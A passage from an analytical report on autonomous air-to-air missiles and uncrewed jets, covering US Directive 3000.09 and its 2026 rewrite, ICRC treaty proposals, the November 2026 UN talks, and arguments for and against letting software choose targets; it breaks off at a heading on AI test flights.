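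Other governments' positions are less clear. Edwards's *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, counts 130 countries in favour of binding rules and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. American and Russian opposition kept a conference in November 2026 from agreeing to negotiate a treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But a government can oppose a treaty without believing that the pilot's decision covers everything a missile does. It may want to keep the option of building weapons that choose their own targets.

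Governments' purchases may be more informative. The AMRAAM has 42 customer countries. Only a dozen countries oppose a treaty, and one of them, Russia, is not a customer, so at least about 30 customers do not oppose one. They apparently see no conflict between that position and owning a missile that can lock on after launch. A purchase does not show how a government would describe the pilot's role, but these purchases suggest that many countries that do not side with Washington in Geneva also accept such missiles.

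### How Directive 3000.09 sorts weapons

The American rules are in DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The version that took effect on 25 January 2023 covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, among other weapons, but not munitions that an operator steers by hand.

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Operator-supervised weapons also belong to this category. Their design lets operators step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, but the weapons can still pick targets and attack them if nobody steps in. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

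The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while that of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people intend it to do. A missile whose seeker could pick out an aircraft unaided can therefore still count as semi-autonomous, as long as its users intend it to attack only the targets they selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, but the operator must decide which targets to engage.

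The directive also limits how broadly an operator can select targets. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific target group, but a type of aircraft is not. A pilot may therefore fire at four fighters flying together and let the missile determine which one to hit, but a pilot who sends a missile to attack any Su-27 it finds has not selected a target in the directive's sense. This limit is important for automatic target recognition because such software recognises types. It may help a missile find a target that a person chose, but it may not replace that choice by matching an aircraft to a type.

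The department's directive classifies "fire and forget" and lock-on-after-launch munitions as semi-autonomous if they rely on tactics, techniques and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only selected targets in its acquisition basket when it switches on. The classification depends on how crews use the missile as well as on how engineers built it. A crew can choose the moment and direction of the shot, keep sending updates, or hold fire when other aircraft are close. The directive sets no minimum probability, so procedures that work 99 and 80 times in 100 could both qualify if neither crew could have done better. There is a separate dispute over whether the classification holds when another aircraft does enter the basket.

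These invented cases show how the definitions would apply on a plain reading.

| Case | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot fires at one tracked aircraft, and the seeker locks on in flight | Semi-autonomous, if procedures aim to keep other aircraft out of the basket | No |
| A pilot fires at a flight of four, and the missile picks one | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A missile searches an area and attacks any aircraft of one enemy type | Autonomous | Yes |
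| An uncrewed jet shoots down missiles aimed at it, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | No |
| The same jet finds and attacks enemy fighters, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | Yes |

### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The officials have to verify that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, that the design and planned use account for risks to anyone who is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. They also check that the weapon will finish an engagement within the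 time and area its users intended, or else break off or request operator input.

The requirement to break off or get input from the crew also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, even though they are exempt from the senior review. A missile that has lost contact with its crew cannot get their input, so if it goes beyond what they intended, it can comply only by breaking off.

The largest exemption, for semi-autonomous weapons, covers the ordinary air-to-air missile. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. In 2023 the department extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, so an uncrewed jet that protects itself under supervision needs no senior review. The last exemption is for weapons that use only non-lethal,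 non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some electronic jamming.

Two other changes from 2012 are relevant to air combat. The old text required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed aircraft to make sure that a weapon which lost communications would not attack targets that no authorised person had selected. The 2023 text omits that rule, but the effect may be smaller than it looks, because a weapon designed to choose new targets after losing its link would count as autonomous and normally need the senior review. The second change is to the waiver that lets the deputy secretary of defense set aside the senior review in urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause leaves out that exception, although the directive still requires legal reviews in a separate paragraph.

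Missiles stay in service for decades, so the rule on modified weapons may affect them more than the rule on new weapons. An autonomous weapon that has passed the senior review needs another if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A weapon that has never been through the review needs one if a modification makes it autonomous, unless an exemption applies.

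Suppose a manufacturer replaces the hand-coded target-recognition software in a lock-on-after-launch missile with a trained recogniser. If crews still select each target and follow the same procedures, the missile remains semi-autonomous under the directive, and no senior official has to approve the change. If the air force then starts firing the missile into areas where nobody has selected a target, that use needs specific approval, even if the software is the same. The directive therefore regulates how people use the missile more closely than how engineers built it.

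The method matters more in testing. Any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests must itself be tested to confirm that critical safety features have not become worse. That would include a retrained recogniser. Weapons with AI also have to follow the department's ethical principles, one of which calls for an ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The directive does not explain what this means for a missile that takes no orders after launch. Grounding the whole stock after a bad shot might be enough, or designers might have to provide a way to stop a single missile in flight.

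Outsiders cannot check how the department applies any of this to a particular missile. Officials are supposed to document each decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review, but the directive does not require them to publish it. A department spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers. It also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

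### No general "human in the loop"

US policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. CSIS pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase had never appeared in the policy, and it does not appear in the 2023 directive either. The policy requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. A person might exercise that judgment by picking out one aircraft, or by switching on a ship's defensive guns and letting them fire at whatever comes in.

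The department does not define "appropriate". American diplomats say this is deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within one weapon. The Lieber Institute gives the example of a defence against drones, which may need less human input in the moment than a weapon that circles over a city looking for a target. The flexibility is reasonable for a rule that has to cover both, but it also makes the standard hard to fail. The directive does not settle, for example, whether a crew should be able to recall a missile. Tsotniashvili, an expert interviewed by Small Wars Journal (2026), argued that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems".

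Even knowledgeable outsiders can make the policy sound stricter than it is. The Lieber Institute writes that commanders and operators must in practice be able to intervene in and override a weapon's functions when necessary. The directive requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, but only its definition of operator-supervised weapons includes a way for people to stop an engagement. A fire-and-forget missile can qualify as semi-autonomous even if no one can stop it after launch, because the department treats the operator's selection of the target as the human contribution that counts.

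### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on artificial intelligence in the military and the intelligence agencies. He gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* noted that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

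Web and news searches found no new version of the directive by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may be late, or it may have issued an update without publicity. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so some of the new guidance may be secret. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, covers plans for a new command for uncrewed weapons and does not mention the directive. This is only weak evidence that the rewrite is unfinished, because the article is about setting up a headquarters. Until a newer text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide to the rules.

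The memorandum does not specify what the update should contain, and its general aims are in tension. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), issued on the day of signing, promised both faster adoption of AI and controllable systems with clear accountability. Trump told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean a shorter senior review or more exemptions. He also told them to ensure that AI systems are controllable, which he defined as being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A missile with no recall command would fail that definition if the department applied it to each missile in flight. The department could instead apply it to a type of missile over its years in service, in which case being able to withdraw or reprogram the stock would be enough.

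The definitions may also change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating them without starting again. CSIS went further and proposed treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter for the view that the launching pilot decides, because the 2023 directive leaves out systems that are not weapons. Software on the ground that labels a contact as hostile may therefore fall outside the directive, even when the pilot relies on that label to fire.

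The rewrite followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of the company's Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon rejected those terms in February 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). The Pentagon wanted access for any lawful use. The dispute concerned general-purpose models, not the specialised software in missile seekers.

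A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objecting to a hurried revision. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days allowed enough analysis and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American or allied forces and on civilians. He argued that an ally might respond to such an accident by closing its bases or airspace to US forces, and that an enemy who understood this would have a reason to cause one by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. He asked six questions, starting with how the update would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting recommendations. His concern therefore covered ordinary air-to-air missiles and the software that helps a crew choose a target. He asked for answers by 26 June and had received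 none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

The Pentagon has stressed continuity in public. A defense official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is wrong as a description of the directive's text. It could be true of practice if the official meant that a person always decides to launch or switch on the weapon, but then it would also be true of a missile sent out to choose its own target. The statement does not address Gallego's more specific worry about how much testing and review would remain after the rewrite. The department could leave the phrase about human judgment unchanged and still shorten the tests that show whether a seeker attacks the aircraft its crew selected.

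Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that his team had written the 2023 text to adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to put reliability first. He also wanted Congress to protect the human role by law. In air combat there is good reason for that trust, because a missile that goes after the wrong aircraft has usually missed the right one. The incentive to avoid other aircraft is weaker once the chosen target has escaped. An air force that expects only enemies nearby might prefer a seeker that attacks another aircraft to one that gives up, and could judge that seeker more reliable by its own count of enemy aircraft shot down.

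## The view that people must keep meaningful control by law

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want the law to protect aircraft that nobody chose as targets, because an air force's own incentives protect them only weakly. In their view, a pilot who fires a missile controls it only if the pilot knows what it could attack, where and for how long, and can intervene in time to change the result. They call this standard meaningful human control. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into the UN debate in 2013, but states have never agreed on a legal definition.

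The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, has developed this view in the most detail. Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots coalition campaign for it. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules at the UN in November 2026, according to JURIST.

### What the pilot would have to know

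The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) agrees with the view that the launching pilot decides on one point, that a human always makes the decision to launch, whatever the software does afterwards. The ICRC worries that people may make this decision without knowing enough. An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, a general description such as the radar or infrared signature of a type of vehicle. Its user doesn't choose the particular object it will hit, and probably won't know which object that will be or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

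The ICRC argues that to judge such an attack, the user has to consider in advance every strike the weapon could make while it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes. Suppose a pilot fires at a fighter, and two other aircraft could reach the acquisition basket before the seeker switches on. The pilot would have to be satisfied either that all three were lawful targets or that the missile would reject the other two. A pilot may be able to do this for three aircraft and 46 seconds, but could not do it for a weapon that circled over a busy region for hours. The ICRC wants limits on targets, area and time because without them nobody could make the judgment.

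The ICRC cares more about these conditions than about the phrase. In its 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, it wanted human control to guide a treaty even if the text did not list control as a requirement.

### The two proposed bans

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and limit the rest. In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 described this combination as an emerging consensus.

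The effect on air-to-air missiles depends on which of them count as autonomous. The ICRC leaves out weapons whose only relevant autonomy lies in "locking on" to targets that someone has already defined. Its rules therefore don't cover a Sidewinder already locked on to the pilot's target at launch, but they do cover a missile sent to attack any enemy fighter in an area. A missile that locks on after launch is harder to classify, because the crew defined the target but the seeker has to find it again. The ICRC's examples of autonomous weapons already in use include mines, the automatic guns that defend ships, and some loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle until they find a target, but it does not mention air-to-air missiles. If a treaty did cover long-range air-to-air missiles, they would meet some of its rules easily and others only with difficulty.

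One proposed ban would cover weapons whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. The ICRC has machine learning particularly in mind, but its paper is inconsistent about how much of it to rule out. Some passages single out weapons whose functioning can change after activation, while another lists weapons "which incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, without that limit. Under either reading, the ban would cover a seeker that kept learning in flight, which the US Air Force's munitions laboratory has listed as a research interest. A frozen recogniser might also be banned under the wider reading.

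The narrower reading fits the ICRC's reasoning better, because the ICRC wants users to be able to predict a weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty". Few pilots could explain the handwritten code in today's seekers, but testers can tell them how often a seeker picks the wrong one of two aircraft. Testers can measure the same error rate for a trained recogniser, but it would be less dependable in conditions that the tests left out, so this ban would still restrict learned software more than most handwritten software.

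The other ban would cover weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would clearly not cover air-to-air missiles, although they kill aircrew, because their seekers look for aircraft. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or with a target profile that represents a person. The idea comes from the law on landmines, where most states have banned mines that a person sets off but not those meant for vehicles. When the November talks ended, Stop Killer Robots complained specifically about the delay to prohibitions on anti-personnel systems. Combat between fighters does not seem to be treaty supporters' main concern.

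### The proposed limits

The ICRC proposes that the remaining autonomous weapons be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, and gives fighter jets as an example. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day would be off limits, because it may have gone back to civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. A chartered airliner carrying troops would be the equivalent in the air. Military aircraft built on airliner designs are a harder case. The P-8 patrol aircraft, which shares its basic design with the Boeing 737, is military by nature, so a missile could attack it under this rule. But a recogniser trained to accept the P-8's shape might also accept a 737 full of passengers.

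Missiles generally fit within the limits on scale and duration, because each makes a single strike and usually flies for no more than a few minutes, whereas some loitering munitions can search for hours. It is less clear that several missiles sharing data and dividing targets among themselves would do so. The ICRC doubts that a commander could foresee the effects of a complex swarm, and thinks that swarms based on machine learning would probably be unlawful under existing law.

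The ICRC would also restrict autonomous weapons to situations in which civilians and civilian objects are not present. This limit is the hardest to meet in long-range air combat, because airliners use the same sky. In the invented 60 km shot described earlier, the seeker switches on about 35 seconds after launch, and an airliner flying at 0.25 km/s covers almost 9 km in that time. If the seeker can search a circle with a radius of 3 km, the crew would have to account at launch for every airliner within about 12 km of the circle's centre, an area of roughly 430 square kilometres. If they fired from 120 km, the seeker would switch on after about 81 seconds, an airliner could cover 20 km, and the area would roughly quadruple to about 1,700 square kilometres.

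Airliners make this check easier by answering civil transponder queries and keeping to published routes. Governments can also close airspace in wartime, but they sometimes close too little of it. In July 2014, Ukraine had closed airspace over its eastern war zone only up to 32,000 feet. Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was flying at 33,000 feet when a missile fired from the ground destroyed it, killing all 298 people on board.

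A treaty would also have to specify which areas must be free of civilians. If it covered only the airspace the seeker could search, crews could often comply. If it also covered the ground below, they could almost never fire over a populated country, because missiles and wreckage fall to the ground. Even the airspace rule would be stricter than current US policy, which does not forbid a shot near an air route.

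Finally, the ICRC wants people to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it, "to the maximum extent feasible". A recall command seems feasible in principle for a missile with a data link, so under this limit governments would have to explain why their missiles lacked one. The limit would also make turning away after launch harder to defend, if the crew can then no longer follow what the missile is approaching.

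Where supervision is not feasible, the ICRC would require a weapon to destroy or disable itself once it no longer serves the purpose it was launched for. Many munitions destroy themselves after a miss, but that does not protect an aircraft the missile hits by mistake. To protect other aircraft, the missile would have to abort when it could not find the one the crew chose. A missile that aborted easily would waste more shots, and if it disabled itself whenever it lost its data link, an enemy could defeat it by jamming the link. A government that accepted the principle could still argue that the missile should keep searching for a few seconds before aborting.

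### Would this outlaw missiles already in service?

One objection is that a broad definition of autonomous weapons would ban missiles that dozens of countries have owned for decades. Few governments would sign a treaty that disarmed their own fighters, and those that did would be at a disadvantage against those that refused.

The ICRC's proposals can be defended against this objection because they would not ban a weapon just for being autonomous. The ICRC already counts ships' automatic guns as autonomous and would let navies keep them. Its two bans would not remove a missile that uses conventional software to pursue aircraft, and its rules do not cover weapons that only lock on to a target someone has defined. The objection is stronger when it concerns limits on particular uses. A treaty that covered lock-on after launch and required civilians to be absent would leave the AMRAAM legal but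 could forbid a long-range shot across a busy air route. Supporters would probably welcome that result, but an air force defending its own cities while airliners are still landing would not.

Some scholars reject the assumption, shared by the objection and the reply, that weapons in service show how much control is enough. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that militaries have been lowering the standard for decades by fielding weapons that leave people less and less to decide. In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Tom Watts studied air defence systems on land and at sea. They found that operators often had too little time or understanding to question what the system told them, and that states had come to treat this minimal role as normal and acceptable. If so, a treaty that exempted existing weapons would write the lowered standard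 into law.

The ICRC, by contrast, calls its proposed limits on targets "grounded in present practice", because militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles and radars, away from civilians and under supervision. That makes the proposals easier for governments to accept, but also dependent on the practice that Bode criticises. The ICRC shares some of her concern about where practice is heading. It warns that offensive loitering munitions and a widening range of targets are eroding the existing limits, and cites her research on loitering munitions.

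Air-to-air missiles fit part of Bode's account, since the AMRAAM was in service long before the United States wrote the definition that exempts it from senior review. But her evidence comes mainly from operators who watch a screen and react to a machine's recommendation. A pilot who picks out one aircraft and requests permission to fire has much more to decide. Her argument applies better to the last part of a long-range shot, where militaries gradually accepted that nobody needs to see what the seeker has found.

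### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has voted by large majorities to address autonomous weapons, though its resolutions do not bind states. It adopted its first resolution on them in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another in December 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a further resolution by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia voted against all three, while the United States supported the first two and opposed the last.

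Support for a treaty is smaller than these majorities suggest. The 2023 resolution mainly called for a report from the secretary-general, and the 2024 one set up consultations, so a government could vote for both without accepting any new rule. Counts of states that want binding rules, such as the Stop Killer Robots figure of 130, are lower. Midway through the November 2026 conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

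### The expert group's text

Formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an "instrument", which could be binding or non-binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported using this work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

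The July 2026 version contained much of what the ICRC wanted. It prohibited using a lethal autonomous weapon if its users could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It called for human judgment and control, with specific measures to achieve them, and for testing in realistic and varied conditions. For an air-to-air missile, those conditions could include clouds, decoys and a second aircraft in the basket.

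The draft left out two of the ICRC's main proposals. It did not ban weapons that target people, and it dropped a rule in earlier versions that limited attacks to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC still urged states to start negotiations based on the draft.

The experts adopted their report in early September 2026, with the agreement of nearly 130 countries, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch, which supports a treaty, complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

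The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components, "operating together", that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. The objection about accepted missiles applies again here, because this description depends on what the combination can do. A missile that the US directive classes as semi-autonomous because of what its users intend might count as autonomous under the experts' wording. A government could answer that the pilot intervened by choosing the target before launch, but the wording leaves unclear whether intervention that early is enough.

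The words "operating together" could also widen the description beyond the missile. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, and the group's chair maintained that the new phrase meant the same thing. The legal scholar Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026). In a network, one sensor may detect a target, a separate program may confirm it and a third system may fire, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. In air combat, the description might then include the AWACS aircraft that tracks a contact and the software that labels it hostile. This reading would suit people who worry that crews fire based on a label they cannot check, but it would also make it difficult to establish in advance which components make up the weapon.

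Fighters increasingly have to deal with both crewed and uncrewed jets, but the description refers to loss of life. Read literally, it would cover a missile that chose and shot down a jet with a pilot, but not the same missile if the jet were uncrewed.

### The November 2026 conference

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the proposal was weakened, though Løvold favours a treaty. By Thursday evening delegates had bracketed all the operative wording as disputed. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday they were considering a text that committed them to "negotiate" an instrument containing prohibitions and restrictions but left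 its legal status open. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions, and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m.

The members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Supporters fared better than if the talks had collapsed, because drafting will continue, but Russia and the United States each keep a veto over whatever the experts produce.

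Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and that the talks have to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, according to The Irish Times (2026), and preferred voluntary norms at the conference. Both governments can therefore agree that a missile must comply with the laws of war but still refuse any new rule about recall commands or airliners.

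China has taken a position between the two camps. It abstained on the General Assembly's 2023 resolution but has supported a ban on what it calls unacceptable autonomous weapons, which it defines very narrowly. Its 2022 working paper describes such a weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and evolves by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. An AMRAAM-like missile with a recogniser that no longer learns would be lethal and perhaps impossible to recall, but a person would have chosen its target and it would not evolve. China could therefore sign a ban on these terms without giving up any air-to-air missile it is publicly known to have.

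The United Kingdom voted for the 2023 resolution but has resisted a treaty. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The government decides what the context requires, as the American government does with its phrase about appropriate judgment. In 2024 the British government told a House of Lords committee that existing law was a robust framework for regulating weapons. British fighters carry the AMRAAM and the European Meteor, so a strict rule on lock-on after launch would affect Britain directly.

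States that want binding rules can negotiate them outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They did this for landmines. The convention's amended rules of 1996 still allowed anti-personnel mines, and most states agreed on a separate ban the following year. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could go ahead without the United States, Russia or China, but it would not bind them. It could still affect air combat through the countries that buy American missiles. An air force whose government joined would have to establish whether the treaty covered its AMRAAMs, and whether its pilots could fire them at a target identified by an ally outside the treaty.

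## The view that machines should be allowed to choose targets in air combat

Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the US Air Force from 2021 to 2025, opposes a ban on autonomous weapons and thinks that software should eventually decide whom to attack. He said at a discussion in July 2026 that when AI does "a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", the military should "let the AI do it". According to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), he added that the military would have to be confident of this, and that the machine should be better from the start than a person at their best.

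On this view, software would be allowed to attack an enemy aircraft that no person had selected. The argument is mainly about uncrewed jets, which can patrol for long periods with several missiles, whereas a missile meets at most a few aircraft during its short flight. But a jet that chose its own targets would also decide what its missiles attacked, so people would no longer make the choice that lets the US Defense Department call those missiles semi-autonomous.

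### Speed, jamming and rivals

Kendall told a defence forum in December 2023 that "if the human is in the loop, you will lose", according to the US Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He accepted that people could watch the AI, but thought a side whose people tried to intervene would lose.

Michael Byrnes, then an Air Force captain, had made the argument in more detail nine years earlier in *Nightfall* (Byrnes, 2014). He pointed out that people take 200 to 300 milliseconds to react to a simple stimulus, and that a machine could make millions of corrections in that time. He imagined a small uncrewed fighter that closes to gun range, outturns a crewed opponent and puts a shell into a chosen part of the opponent's engine. He also argued that air forces had implicitly admitted that they relied on automation when they adopted guided missiles.

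Reaction time is a better reason to let a machine fly the aircraft than to let it choose targets. Byrnes's imagined fighter shoots only "with clearance to engage", so someone may already have chosen its target. A quarter of a second can decide a turning fight at close range, but in the hypothetical 60 km shot described earlier, the two aircraft would come only 150 metres closer in that time.

Waiting for another person's approval takes longer. Suppose two uncrewed jets fly straight at each other with the same invented speeds and missiles. One fires at 60 km, and its missile arrives 46 seconds later. The other waits 10 seconds for approval and fires at 54 km. Its missile's seeker switches on about 40 seconds after the first shot, so the missile can guide itself by the time its jet is hit, and both jets are probably lost. If approval takes 30 seconds, the second jet is destroyed while its missile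 is still 6 km short of the point where the seeker would switch on, and the missile continues without updates. With these figures, approval must come within about 21 seconds for the seeker to switch on before the jet is hit. A pilot following the same track might answer within that time, but a distant headquarters might not. Either could also give permission before the jets come within range.

Uncrewed jets may even relieve the time pressure. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025) notes that designers intend them to draw fire, extend sensor range and give pilots extra seconds before deciding to strike. Hesitating can kill a pilot, but an air force that loses an uncrewed jet while it waits for approval to fire loses only equipment. The case for letting an uncrewed jet fire without approval is therefore weaker when the jet is cheap and flying alone than when it is protecting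 a crewed aircraft nearby.

Jamming gives supporters a stronger argument, because a fast decision by a human operator is no use if it can't reach the jet. According to CSIS, electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut the link to the operator, leaving most of today's uncrewed systems useless. CSIS also points to the number of people needed, typically three to six for a strike by one small drone in Ukraine. In *Welcome to the future of air combat*, Hunt likewise expected that jamming, and the need to avoid overloading pilots who control uncrewed wingmen, would push designers toward more autonomy.

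An uncrewed jet that loses its link to its operator could go home, finish attacking the aircraft the operator had already chosen, or look for new targets. Only the last option lets software choose the targets. How much an air force would gain by allowing it depends on how often links fail and how many worthwhile targets appear while they are down.

An air force can also make the link harder to jam by moving the controller closer. Received radio power falls with the square of distance, so a transmitter delivers a signal 100 times as strong from 20 km away as from 200 km, and a jammer has to overcome that stronger signal. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* recommends giving the mission leader control, through fast links, when a mission needs quick adjustments. Kendall himself expected crewed aircraft to keep controlling uncrewed ones over reliable links for some time, according to CSIS's *A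 Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2025). But a person then has to fly near the fight, which uncrewed jets were supposed to make less necessary.

One argument for allowing machines to choose targets is that restraint gives an advantage to rivals who do not practise it. Kendall said in Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who's to blame?* (2024) that America's adversaries would field whatever worked, and would relax their constraints further as a battle got harder. In ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall*, an interview from March 2026, he described a race with China toward automated forces and could not say that the United States was winning. CSIS argues that indefinite caution "is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine.

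There is little evidence about what rivals are doing in air combat. CSIS writes in one place that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems, and in another that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from navigation to the strike by itself. Its closest example, the Russian V2U, attacks ground targets. The argument currently depends on a forecast, and it would become much stronger if an opponent fielded jets that fired without approval and won because of it.

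Kendall also doubts that a ban could work. Kendall (2026) writes in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* that the difference between a weapon that needs a person's approval and one that does not may be a single digital switch, and that a government could secretly build in a way for software to close it. Inspectors would need detailed designs that no state would hand over. He considers a ban on arming uncrewed systems no better, since it would tend to cover cruise missiles and other fire-and-forget weapons that no major power would give up. The difficulty of detecting cheating is a serious problem that treaty supporters have to answer, but it does not show that delegating the decision is wise. An air force that thought it unwise could forbid it in its own rules.

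### How far supporters would go

Kendall's position has moved back and forth. In May 2024, after an hour in a fighter flown by AI, he said he would trust it to decide whether to launch weapons, according to KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader for a historic ride*. But he also said there would always be human oversight when weapons were used, as Fortune (2024) reported. In the ChinaTalk interview, he called it "good" to prevent completely autonomous killing with no human in the loop and said that laws and policies already prohibited it, although Directive 3000.09 does not. Four months after that interview, he said "let the AI do it".

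These statements are consistent if Kendall expects delegation to come after years of testing and considers setting the rules beforehand and watching to be oversight. His 2023 warning against intervening implies this kind of oversight. But a supervisor who must not intervene cannot stop a wrong shot and can only prevent the next jet from taking off.

Few others argue for delegation as openly. Baykar, the Turkish company that makes the Kizilelma uncrewed jet, says the aircraft will eventually patrol and intercept autonomously in designated airspace. The Strategist's *Not today, but soon* (2026) takes this to include decisions to launch missiles, and suggests that "designated airspace" may mean zones where anything in the air is a permitted target. The CSIS paper on autonomy predicts that software will soon select and engage targets without an operator, and calls for the US military to start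 experimenting in exercises.

The Air Force officers who run these programmes want much of the same technology but say that a person will authorise each shot. "There will be a person that consents to weapons coming off an airplane," Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel said in DefenseScoop's *'Live, live, die'*. He imagined an airman reviewing the possible targets and telling the jet which to spare and which to destroy. Another official quoted there compared the uncrewed jet to an extension of the pilot's own weapons bay. Both descriptions fit the view that the person who launches the weapon has made the decision, even though that person may now be in a different aircraft.

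That official also said the person would be "in or on the loop", which would allow a large change in the person's role. Someone on the loop watches and can stop a shot but doesn't have to approve it, so the jet fires if that person does nothing or the link fails.

### What the AI did in test flights

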